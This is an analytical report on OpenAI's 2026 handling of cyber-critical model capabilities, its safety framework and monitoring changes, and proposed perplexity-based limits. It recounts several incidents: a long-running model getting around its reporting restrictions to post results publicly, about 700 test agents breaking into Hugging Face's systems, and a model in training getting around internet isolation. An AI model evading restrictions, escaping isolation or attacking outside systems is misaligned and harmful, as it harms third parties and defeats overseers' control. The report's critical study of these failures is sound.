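A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that tests over the previous few days had led the company to conclude, the night before, that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level.

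OpenAI had named the ability in 2023 and knew what to test for, but its public warning came only days after the decisive results, compared with six months in its own example. It didn't mention any earlier forecast of the date. Others had some reason to expect the news, since Claude Mythos Preview had made the same kind of leap in April.

OpenAI had also changed the meaning of "Critical". In 2023 the first part of the definition covered unknown flaws in *all* software projects, but in 2025 OpenAI narrowed this to many well-defended critical systems. Anyone who forecast a date for Critical in 2023 would have been forecasting a more extreme ability than the 2025 definition describes.

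OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. It had also promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. But on 18 August it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meanwhile, it paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and continued the rest.

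Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those controls count as the safeguards it was supposed to specify. Read strictly, the promise required OpenAI to stop all further development of Astra until it had written down the standard. Either way, OpenAI did not have the update ready in time.

### A known ability, an unforeseen use

OpenAI's other problems in 2026 concerned its models' behavior more than their capabilities. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although OpenAI had written in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026.

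When OpenAI let some employees use the model, the model misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. In one task, OpenAI told it to report its results only on an internal messaging service, but it got around its restrictions and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such obstacles.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be low in severity.

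The more serious case also happened that July, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 700 agents took part. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week later. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

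The ability was no surprise, because OpenAI had rated Sol as High and was running the test to measure this skill. In the 2025 framework, it had warned in general terms that a model that could hack and work independently for long periods might get around its restrictions and monitoring. But it hadn't expected its agents to attack an outside company during a test. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Later tests led it to believe that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in.

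OpenAI needed to apply its existing safeguards to the test as well. A wider margin would not have helped, because the models were already above the threshold.

OpenAI could also have discovered the behaviour beforehand. After the incident, it built a simulation that gives a model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs. If the runs are independent, five would have a 98% chance of revealing the behaviour at least once. Somebody only had to think of the test, which required no scaling law or sophisticated forecast. Astra made no such attempts, which is encouraging, though a test modelled on one incident mainly shows whether a model would repeat it.

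### Correction, or harm first?

OpenAI sees its experience with the long-running model as support for iterative deployment. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company must also monitor its models in limited use and be ready to pause.

OpenAI changed a good deal after the break-in. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. For models at Sol's level or above, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, which uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the activity it monitors. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each new stage of development. By then the company had also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The break-in was far less severe than the harm the framework is meant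 to prevent, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

On the less favourable reading, the frameworks promised safeguards before harm, but OpenAI provided many of them afterwards. The harm also fell on a company that had no part in the test. The corrections did not fully work either. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI announced stronger isolation from the internet on 18 August, but on 20 September a model in training got around it and gained limited access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

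The long-running model mostly met the conditions for learning from mistakes (early notice, limited damage and a way to undo them), because OpenAI was watching a small group of users. OpenAI withdrew the public post quickly but couldn't fully undo its effects, because others had already copied the idea. Six later record-setting entries in a public contest cite it.

The break-in at Hugging Face failed the first condition, since OpenAI took a week to find out. The damage seems to have stayed limited because of the agents' goal, which METR thinks was mainly to learn how the test was scored, and not because of OpenAI's safeguards, which hadn't detected the attack. So the favourable reading fits the first case fairly well, but not the second. OpenAI's later models may be safer because of what it learned, but the next unforeseen use could come from a model with Astra's abilities, and taking a week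 to discover it could then allow much more harm.

### A limit on the loss

OpenAI has since proposed tying safety thresholds to a quantity that developers can predict. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the plan, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put forward around the start of December. Companies would agree on limits to their models' capabilities and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit. The limits would be based mainly on *perplexity*, along with other tests. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1.

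Setting a limit on loss would solve one problem with thresholds for hacking or AI research. A developer can forecast the loss before training starts and choose a training budget that stays within the limit, rather than learning from later tests that it has already crossed a threshold. It would still have to guess which abilities come with a given loss.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because the company measures them on its internal code. Leaving out reasoning is the more serious weakness, because the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of the progress between them.
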